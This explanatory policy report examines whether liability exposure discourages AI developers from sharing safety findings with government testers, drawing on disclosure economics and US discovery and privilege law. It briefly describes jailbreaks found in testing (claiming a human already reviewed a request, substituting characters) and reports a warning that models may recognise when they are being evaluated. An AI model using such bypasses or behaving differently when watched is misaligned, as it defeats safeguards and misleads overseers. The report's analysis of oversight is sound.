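# Whether liability exposure deters AI developers from sharing safety findings with government evaluators

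## Which government bodies test AI models, and what developers give them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain those capabilities. Since 2023 the American and British governments have also run testing centers, and most of the large American developers let at least one of them examine their models, often before release. Developers do this by agreement, so much of what they know about a model reaches the government only if they choose to share it. A company that reports a weakness in its model also creates evidence that it knew about the weakness. How much this deters developers from sharing what they find is hard to determine, partly because the answer differs from one body of law to the next.

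In one hypothetical case, a developer's staff find four weeks before release that their new model can be coaxed into guiding a user of modest skill through breaking into an electric utility's control systems. They patch the model against the prompts that produced this behavior, but they are not sure they have found all such prompts. A government tester is about to examine the model, and the staff can either share their write-up or say nothing and let the tester look for problems unaided. Sharing it would let the tester check the patch and warn the agencies that protect utilities. But it would also put a dated account of the flaw outside the company, and if someone later used the model to cut off a city's power, the victims' lawyers would want to read that account.

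Liability is the legal responsibility to pay compensation or a penalty for a harm or a breach of duty. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took all reasonable care, and American courts apply a version of it to sellers of defective products. The write-up in the example is most relevant to negligence, where much depends on what the developer knew or should have known.

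Liability exposure is the total of the damages, penalties, lost contracts and legal defense costs that an act could lead to, weighted by their probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $200 million counts as $2 million. The Trump administration seems content to rely mostly on general law to deal with harms from AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the president's "AI czar", has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

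### Evaluator, regulator and customer

Governments deal with AI developers as evaluators, regulators and customers. As an evaluator, a government tests models but has no power to punish developers. As a regulator, it can investigate, fine or restrict a company, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can in the United States when it enforces consumer-protection law. As a customer, it buys AI systems and can stop buying them. The American government became a much larger customer in May 2026, when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

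The developer in the example may mean to share its finding only with the evaluator, but these offices work closely together. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI, and its leaders include the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In the main American testing program, evaluators from across government may also join an evaluation, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Officials with very different powers therefore meet regularly and have an interest in the same finding. This doesn't prove that a finding given to a tester reaches the FTC or a contracting officer, and confidentiality terms may forbid it.

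Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, cites the export controls that the administration placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case of officials deeming a model unsafe for release. A developer that interprets the controls this way has a reason for caution about sharing safety findings, apart from the risk of private lawsuits.

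### CAISI and UK AISI

The principal civilian tester of AI models in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then gave it its current name in autumn 2026, after the president told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that, despite its growing role, the center lacked permanent legal standing as of May 2026.

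CAISI works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for pre-deployment evaluation (testing by an outside body before a model's release), assessment after release, and joint research. Neither announcement names Meta, so SecureWorld slightly overstated participation when it concluded that every major American frontier developer now takes part.

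NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or give results. The count suggests that testing is routine, but it does not show how much developers told the testers during the evaluations.

Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because a released model will normally refuse to write malicious code, and separate filters may block answers the model would have given. A tester who gets only refusals learns how well the safeguards hold but little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters when the test material is dangerous or secret.

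On its current page, NIST describes the job of its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and evaluations.

The British government set up the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in February 2025, and houses it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and it has no statutory power to demand a model or fine a company that holds something back. A developer that refuses either institute therefore risks losing goodwill and perhaps political favor, but faces no penalty from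 the institute itself. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage third-party evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role in testing when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. He instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military networks. After consulting other officials, its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier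 model".

The president also told the agencies to design an entirely voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early to strengthen their defenses. The 30 days precede release to those other trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch, though press accounts tend to describe the period simply as one before release. Anthropic had followed such a sequence in April 2026, when it announced that select partners would get its Mythos model before any wider release. The order also bars using this section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that declines to take part does not violate the order.

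Two limits of the order matter for disclosure. First, its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. The developer that found the utility attack could go to either the NSA or CAISI, but one that found its model could help with a nerve agent would have only CAISI's agreements to turn to. Second, the framework provision covers access to models, with no request for the developer's own test results and no duty to report incidents. Access comes with "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but the order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government, so any real protection must come from the agreements themselves or some other law.

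The details should be in the framework, which is not public. An official told Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that the administration had finished it by the August 1 deadline. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on it on August 4. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House still had not released the text. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's.

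Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the public cannot learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators apply or who the trusted partners are. He worries mainly about public trust, but the secrecy also makes legal risk harder to estimate. A smaller developer that missed the briefing cannot tell what the government would ask of it or who would see the answers. Londoño also asks whether a developer that makes a false safety claim can still be liable for the damage if the government clears the model anyway. The June order does not settle this.

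### What developers hand over

A developer can give an evaluator results from its own tests, incident reports, design details, and access to the model. The evaluator needs access to the model to make its own findings, because the other three depend on the developer's candor.

A tester with access to a model writes its own prompts and draws its own conclusions. According to SecureWorld, CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic revealed that a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic then patched both weaknesses. Anthropic did not need to know about the weaknesses beforehand or admit to them. Evaluators do not even need the developer's consent to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

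Developers set the terms for testing their unreleased models, so access can be limited. The clearest figures come from private evaluators, whose access may or may not be worse than that of government evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before public release but that it got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR, which reported the SecureBio case, also quoted Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, as saying that the usual notice before a public release is 10 to 14 days. The June order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, which would just meet the AEF-1 figure.

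More time doesn't solve every problem with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly recognize when people are watching them, so a test may not show how they behave otherwise. A visiting tester could easily miss a route into the utility that the developer's staff had found after months with the model.

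With the developer's own test results, an evaluator would know where to look. These results include the prompts that worked, how often they worked, and the experiments that were abandoned. An evaluator who receives only some of these results can't easily tell what is missing. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are of limited help because they can include little detail about how the developer reached its results.

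Incident reports describe what a model did during training, testing or customer use. Access to the model is a poor substitute for these reports, because the incident happened on systems the evaluator never saw and the evaluator may not be able to reproduce it. After a series of incidents in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators, which may make more of these reports public, though these evaluators are private rather than government bodies.

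Design details cover how the developer trained the model, what data it used, and how the model's filters work. They help a tester judge whether a patch removes a weakness or merely hides it. They are also trade secrets, and a company might guard them just as closely if nobody could sue it, so withholding them is weak evidence that liability deters disclosure. It is better evidence when a developer doesn't disclose a known failure, although embarrassment and fear of losing customers could also be the cause.

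Because of these differences, the developer in the example can hand over the model, withhold the write-up, and still truthfully say that the government had full access. Withholding the write-up leaves the public no worse off if the tester finds the flaw, but if the tester misses it, the government lacks the one document that would have helped.

### The White House accord

A newer set of promises concerns auditors rather than government testers. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page commitment to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator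 is to make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors is to receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The reports go to directors, and no layer of the accord sends them to CAISI or any other government evaluator. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The meaning of "independent" therefore depends heavily on whom each company hires. For a related role, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, announcing in mid-September that the firm's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed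 the potential conflict.

Trump called the standards "morally binding". They appear to have no legal force, and as of October the administration had released nothing that gave the Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing them, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. But the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

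The companies have since agreed on dates. After a meeting with the task force on December 3, 2026, the White House announced that they would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies keep to this timetable, a finding like the one about the utility could soon appear in an internal team's records, an auditor's report and a board committee's papers, whether or not anyone has told CAISI.

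## How liability affects the choice to test, record and share

In the utility example, the developer's staff chose to look for ways to attack a utility with the model, and then chose to write down what they found. Only then could the developer decide whether to show the write-up to a government tester. Liability affects all three decisions, and a rule that encourages one can discourage another. For instance, if a law punished developers for withholding findings, they might share more of their findings but deliberately test less.

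A developer that tests its model can fix what it finds, which makes harm and lawsuits less likely. But under some rules, a company that knew of a danger pays more than one that didn't. A written record helps colleagues repair a flaw and can later show that the company took care, but it can also show a jury that the company released the model despite knowing about the flaw. Sharing the record with government evaluators lets them help but also adds witnesses outside the company. Whether a court could obtain the evaluators' copy depends on rules of evidence.

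### Testing when the law requires disclosure

Economists have studied these incentives mainly for sellers who can investigate their goods before a sale. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that sellers investigate too much if the law lets them keep the results secret. They can use good results to raise the price and hide bad ones, so an investigation can only help them. If sellers must disclose whatever they learn, bad results lower the price, so they investigate only when the information is worth its cost.

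Shavell assumed that the buyer and the seller know equally little at the start. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If the law requires disclosure, the owner does better not to check, because buyers will then assume the house is average. Yet a survey is most useful for a house like this, since the damage could be repaired. Bar-Gill and Porat still found mandatory disclosure more efficient in their basic model, but voluntary disclosure can do better when the cost of investigating varies or the seller can make repairs before the sale.

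AI developers are often in the homeowner's position: they have suspicions before they run a test, because they know what data they trained a model on and where its predecessors failed. A duty to disclose would therefore most discourage testing by developers with the most reason to worry about their models' hacking skills. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a compromise that requires disclosure only after the sale, which discourages investigation less. But if an AI developer reported only after release, the government would lose the chance to help before anyone could misuse the model.

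Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached a more extreme result in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In their model, sellers test and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in the model, so if the law permits silence, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result. The seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires disclosure and sellers obey, buyers infer from silence only that the seller hasn't tested, so it can stay ignorant without arousing suspicion. The result applies to AI only loosely, because serious tests of frontier models take experts days or weeks, and a silent developer may not have paid for them.

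In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that each sell a different product. A firm can learn *h*, the expected harm from its product, only by paying a cost *k* for testing. Buyers can't see whether a firm has tested. The firm's profit, π(*h*), falls as buyers' estimate of the harm rises. In the first version of the model, the firm isn't liable for any harm.

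If disclosure is mandatory, the value of a test to the firm is its average profit once buyers learn the true harm, minus its profit when they assume average harm, or E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]). If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes a result only if it is better than what buyers would infer from silence. Otherwise it stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested. The test is then worth the extra profit from good results, weighted by their probability, and bad results cost the firm nothing beyond the price of the test.

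A firm can value a test much more when it may withhold a bad result, as an invented example shows. Harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and profit is (10 − *h*)²/4, where *h* is the harm buyers expect. This formula is based on one version of the linear demand curve that Polinsky and Shavell analyze. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested firm earns 9, while a tested one earns 16 or 4, for an average of 10, so the test is worth 1. If disclosure is instead voluntary and 40 percent of firms test, half of those get a bad result and withhold it. Buyers can't distinguish them from the 60 percent that didn't test, so they infer an expected harm of 4.5 from silence, and a silent firm earns about 7.6. A test offers an even chance of earning 16 instead, so it is worth about 4.2, roughly four times as much as under mandatory disclosure.

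Firms therefore learn more when disclosure is voluntary, but they share more of what they know with buyers when it is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society. The government could resolve this conflict by also dictating which tests firms run, but regulators rarely know enough to do this well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of required tests for a frontier model would probably have larger gaps, since developers keep discovering capabilities that nobody had thought to test for.

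Enforcing disclosure rules involves a similar trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, studied a firm that risks a fine if it withholds what it knows. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads the firm to search for less information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

In all of these models, the disclosure reaches buyers, who then pay more or less for the product. A government evaluator isn't a buyer, so a result that a developer reports in confidence need not affect sales. The commercial motive for hiding bad results is therefore weaker in private dealings with CAISI or UK AISI than in the models, unless the results leak. Legal consequences then play a larger part in the decision.

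### Reporting to an authority that can punish

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes people who have already done something harmful and can confess to an enforcement agency. The agency has a probability *p* of investigating anyone who stays silent, and it makes the guilty pay a sanction *s*. Those who confess pay a smaller sanction *r* for certain. A person who cares only about the average cost confesses if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. Such a company, facing a 10 percent chance of investigation and a $50 million fine, would confess if doing so cost it $5 million or less.

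Such a discount doesn't encourage people to do harm, because they expect to pay the same amount whether or not they confess. The agency saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess, and people who dislike risk gain from knowing what they will pay. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best system with self-reporting is always better than the best system without it.

In the model, a developer that reports pays *r* and the matter is closed. A developer that shares a finding with CAISI gets no such assurance, because CAISI has no fine to reduce and can't stop the FTC from investigating or a victim from suing. The developer is still exposed to both, and sharing may add to that exposure by making the finding easier to prove. Someone with authority over those claims would have to limit them before the developer could compare a known cost of reporting with the risk of staying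 silent. One way to do this is a safe harbor, a rule that limits the legal consequences of a disclosure when stated conditions are met.

### Knowledge-based and strict liability

Under knowledge-based liability, an injured person must prove that the defendant knew about the danger. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has argued that tort law rewards companies for ignorance. *Choosing Ignorance* (Wagner 1997) argues that a manufacturer of toxic products can generally avoid liability by doing no safety research, because neither its victims nor government programs are likely to do it. A manufacturer that does the research voluntarily may discover a long-term risk and give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) proposes that liability rules should make companies investigate risks they have chosen not to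 learn about, as well as disclose the ones they know.

The usual reply is that negligence also covers what a company should have known. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts can hold a company to reasonable practice even when the rest of its industry does less. They cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap test for a catastrophic capability couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the test would have shown.

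This reply is right about the law, but the practical problem Wagner raises remains, because the victim still has to show what the missing test would have found. This may take years of research for a chemical that causes disease decades later. It's often easier for an AI model, since anyone with access to a released model can try the attack again. But outsiders usually can't rerun tests on a version the developer never released or has withdrawn. Wagner's argument therefore seems weaker for flaws in public models than for what developers might learn from internal ones.

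Strict liability largely removes the reward for ignorance, because the company pays whether or not it knew. When Polinsky and Shavell added strict liability to their model, it no longer mattered whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, because buyers expect full compensation for any harm and so aren't deterred by bad news. If buyers can also reduce the harm by taking precautions, the firm has a reason to disclose even unfavorable findings, since it pays for the accidents that the precautions would prevent. An evaluator that improves a patch or warns electric utilities reduces harm much as these buyers do, so this result is the closest formal support for sharing findings with a government tester.

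Their result for negligence is less useful here. They found that negligence gives firms the same incentives to disclose as no liability would, because every firm takes exactly the care that courts require and so never has to pay damages. They also assumed that firms choose their level of care before learning how dangerous the product is, whereas the dispute in the utility example would probably be over what the developer did after learning of the danger.

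### A worked example

An example shows how these rules affect the utility developer. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. Suppose an attack on the utility would cause $100 million in harm and still has a 4 percent chance of happening after the patch. Under a purely knowledge-based rule, the developer pays for the whole harm if a plaintiff proves it knew about the flaw, and pays nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the plaintiff has a 30 percent chance of proving this if the finding stays inside the company, and a 70 percent chance if the developer has shared it.

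If the developer keeps the finding to itself, its expected liability is 0.04 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $1.2 million. If it shares the finding and nothing else changes, its expected liability is 0.04 × 0.7 × $100 million, or $2.8 million, which is $1.6 million more.

However, the tester may find prompts that the patch missed, which would reduce the probability of an attack. Sharing becomes cheaper for the developer if that probability falls below about 1.7 percent, because 0.017 × 0.7 × $100 million is roughly the $1.2 million it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. Whether the attack would cost $100 million or $10 billion, the tester has to remove more than four-sevenths of the remaining risk for sharing to be cheaper. That would be hard to do in a short evaluation, though it could happen if the patch had missed a whole family of prompts.

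If the tester halves the risk to 2 percent, the expected harm to the public falls from $4 million to $2 million. But the developer's expected liability rises from $1.2 million to $1.4 million, so the developer has a financial reason to withhold the finding even though sharing it would prevent $2 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't need to prove what the developer knew. The developer expects to pay $4 million if it stays silent and $2 million if the tester halves the risk. Even a reduction from 4 percent to 3.9 percent lowers the expected payment by $100,000, so the developer gains from sharing whenever the saving exceeds the cost of working with the tester.

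The same numbers can illustrate Wagner's complaint about the earlier decision to test. Suppose the developer never looked for the flaw, and the probability of an attack without a patch is 8 percent. Under the knowledge-based rule, its expected liability is zero, although the expected harm has doubled to $8 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $8 million, and testing would save it $4 million.

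Ordinary negligence falls between these rules. It matters a good deal in practice because American courts mostly judge design flaws, which every unit of a product shares, by standards close to negligence. Suppose a plaintiff who can't prove the developer knew about the flaw still wins half the time by showing that it should have known. The developer's chance of paying is then 0.65 if it keeps the finding internal and 0.85 if it shares it, so its expected liability is $2.6 million or $3.4 million. To make sharing cheaper, the developer now has to remove only about a quarter of the risk, bringing it down to about 3.1 percent. A developer that never tested expects to pay $4 million, more than if it had tested and said nothing. The reply to Wagner therefore works if courts enforce the "should have known" standard often enough.

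The example may also exaggerate the danger of sharing, because it treats proof of knowledge as proof of fault. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must also show that the developer responded unreasonably to what it knew, and a developer that consulted a government tester and followed its advice has a decent defense. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability exposure. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who found support among judges, attorneys and insurers for the view that good governance records can reduce it. But a record of sound procedures is different from a memo about a flaw that the staff aren't sure they have fixed. The memo helps a developer that delays its release to check the patch, but hurts one that releases on schedule without checking.

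Punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, can reverse the original comparison. Suppose a jury would add $200 million if it found that the developer had concealed a flaw it knew about. Under the knowledge-based rule, the expected liability from silence rises to 0.04 × 0.3 × $300 million, or $3.6 million, while the expected liability from sharing stays at $2.8 million. Sharing is then cheaper even if the tester achieves nothing, and this holds for any punitive award above about $133 million.

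Relying on this threat has two problems. First, a developer that doesn't volunteer a finding to a tester with no right to demand it hasn't clearly concealed anything in the legal sense, unless it owed some other duty, such as a duty to warn a military buyer. Second, punitive damages increase the expected cost of knowing about a problem. A developer that tests could previously limit its expected liability to $1.2 million by staying silent, but its cheapest option now costs $2.8 million. A developer that never tests still expects to pay nothing under the knowledge-based rule, so the financial benefit of not knowing has more than doubled.

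Formal models of penalties for withholding information reach different conclusions. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* found that a seller discloses less often as the damages for withholding information, or the chance of getting caught, rise. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. The explanation depends on a buyer paying a price, so it may not apply to disclosure to an evaluator. Marinovic and Varas's *No news is good news* (2016) studied companies that investors can sue for hiding bad news. It found that the threat of litigation leads companies to disclose less good news, but that a stricter legal environment may still be an efficient way to get information to investors.

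### What the models predict and what they leave out

Developers currently work with CAISI and UK AISI by agreement, an arrangement closest to the models' voluntary disclosure case. If the models are right, developers will test a good deal, publicize favorable results and be slower to share unfavorable ones. They will be most willing to share a bad result when the evaluator can do something about it that they can't, such as checking it against classified information about attacks on utilities. A new duty to disclose, with no duty to test, would lead developers to test less in the areas that worry them most. A move toward strict liability would encourage both testing and sharing. These predictions cover only the direction of each effect, and estimating its size requires looking at industries where legislatures have already protected reports.

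The models also leave out much of what a company would consider, including reputation, which could either discourage or encourage sharing. A leaked report of a dangerous flaw could frighten customers, but a developer that regularly deals with the same government office may lose more if officials discover that it held something back. The worked example includes neither loss, and for a company that depends on government goodwill, either could easily exceed a $1.6 million difference in expected liability.

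Competitors also affect a developer's decision to share. Polinsky and Shavell gave each firm a different product so that one firm's disclosure would not affect another's. But AI developers build similar systems, and a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat a rival's. A developer that shares such a flaw may help its competitors fix their models while making its own look worse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes to address this by giving safety information from other developers only to those that contribute their own. Commercially sensitive details about how companies build their models would go to the government alone. A developer could then gain from sharing even if the evaluator gave it no help with its own flaw.

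The worked example also assumes that the developer pays the damages itself. If an insurer pays, the developer has less reason to fear a lawsuit but also less reason to reduce the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the insured risk from AI agents (systems that act with little or no human oversight) is covered by general policies whose premiums don't account for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. They want insurers to use performance test results when setting premiums. This would reward developers for testing and keeping records, at least when the results are good.

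Perhaps the most important omission is that people within a company have different interests in these decisions. Safety staff want a record so that the next team can finish the repair. Lawyers worry that a carelessly worded email will end up in front of a jury, and may advise staff to discuss a finding by phone or not to speculate in writing. A lawyer has more to fear from permitting records than from discouraging them, because the damage a document does in a lawsuit is easy to see, while it's much harder to trace an accident to the lack of a record.

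Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear industry practiced "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, while its formal compliance procedures continued. The research they cite is about governance, not fear of lawsuits, but it suggests that an organization can lose track of a danger without anyone deciding to hide it.

Caution about records can lead to advice that is bad even for the company. Suppose the tester in the worked example could reduce the risk of an attack to 1 percent. Under the knowledge-based rule, sharing would then lower the developer's expected liability from $1.2 million to $700,000. A lawyer who considered only how much sharing would help the plaintiff's case would still advise against it.

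## How a shared finding can reach a court or an enforcement agency

In the United States, if the developer in the utility example keeps its write-up from a government tester, plaintiffs can usually still get it from the developer. A lawyer who wants the write-up withheld from the tester may assume otherwise. Suppose the developer releases the model on schedule, and eight months later a criminal gang uses it to cut off a city's power for three days. A patient who depends on a ventilator at home dies, and her family sues the developer in California.

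### Obtaining the write-up from the developer

At first the family's lawyers would know little beyond what newspapers had printed. The developer would ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refused, the suit would move to discovery, where each side can compel the other to hand over documents. In federal court, a party can demand anything relevant to a claim or defense, as long as it isn't privileged and the burden of producing it is proportionate. California's courts apply a similarly broad rule. The lawyers would request records of every test of the model's ability to attack industrial control systems, and they could question under oath the staff who ran them. The developer would have to produce the write-up from its own files whether or not CAISI had a copy.

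Deleting the write-up would worsen the company's legal position. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a federal judge finds that it destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable to the company, or rule for the plaintiff.

Courts rarely excuse a company from producing a document in discovery because it contains trade secrets. Instead, they issue a protective order that restricts who may see the document and how they may use it. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, news organizations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole anonymized sample (Jones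 Walker, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Evidence can also move from one suit to another. In May, OpenAI had to give the copyright plaintiffs three of its executives' testimony from Elon Musk's suit over the company's conversion to a for-profit business (Weld, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*, 2026).

Some companies have argued for a "self-critical analysis" privilege that would protect candid internal reviews, but courts have rarely accepted it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews that a company conducts before an accident. It said companies have good reasons to conduct such reviews even if plaintiffs may read them.

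The earlier worked example put the chance of proving what the developer knew at 30 percent if it stayed silent and 70 percent if it shared. If discovery raises the first figure to 60 percent, the developer's expected liability under a knowledge-based rule is $2.4 million when it stays silent and $2.8 million when it shares. The tester then has to remove only about a seventh of the remaining risk to make sharing cheaper, instead of four-sevenths.

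Some gap remains because many suits settle or fail before discovery. To survive a motion to dismiss, the family must allege specific facts, which is hard if they have never heard of the write-up. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), noted that people harmed by AI may never sue because they can't tell what went wrong, and that published safety information can make cases easier to bring. But a confidential report to CAISI helps the family at this stage only if somebody leaks or releases it.

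### Privilege and selective waiver

The developer can also lose a privilege by sharing. A privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications from discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares because it expects litigation. The write-up probably qualifies for neither, since engineers wrote it to get a flaw fixed. Copying a lawyer on the email wouldn't change that. Even if the write-up were privileged, the facts it describes would not be, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so the family could still ask the staff what they saw the model do.

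Having lawyers commission the tests doesn't reliably protect the results from disclosure. After a 2019 data breach, lawyers for the bank Capital One commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020 because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. Judges also look more closely at companies that seem to overuse the privilege label. In September 2026, a California federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents in litigation over social media addiction. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a culture of abuse and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

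Suppose, though, that the developer also has a memo in which its lawyers assess whether the patch was adequate and how a jury would view it. The memo is probably privileged. If the developer gives it to CAISI, it will want to keep withholding it from the family, an arrangement lawyers call selective waiver. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, allowed this in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). A law firm had investigated possible bribery at Diversified, and the company gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court let Diversified withhold the report from a private plaintiff because it feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

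Most other appeals courts have disagreed. The leading cases are *Permian Corp. v. United States* (D.C. Circuit, 1981), *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (Third Circuit, 1991), *In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare* (Sixth Circuit, 2002), *In re Qwest Communications* (Tenth Circuit, 2006) and *In re Pacific Pictures* (Ninth Circuit, 2012). These courts reasoned that the privilege exists to make clients candid with their lawyers, and that protecting advice they have shown to the government doesn't serve that purpose. Westinghouse, Columbia/HCA and Qwest lost even though they had confidentiality agreements with the government. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is less strict. In *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993), it found a waiver but left open whether a company could keep the privilege if the government had promised confidentiality.

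Two other rules limit how much protection a company loses by sharing documents. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that deliberately gives a federal agency one privileged document has to produce other privileged documents on the same subject only if fairness requires considering them together. And a company usually loses work-product protection only if it shows the material to an adversary or someone likely to pass it to one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that a company kept this protection after sharing a document with its independent auditor. A developer could make the same argument about sharing with CAISI, which can't punish it, but the argument is weaker if CAISI staff share what they receive with enforcement agencies.

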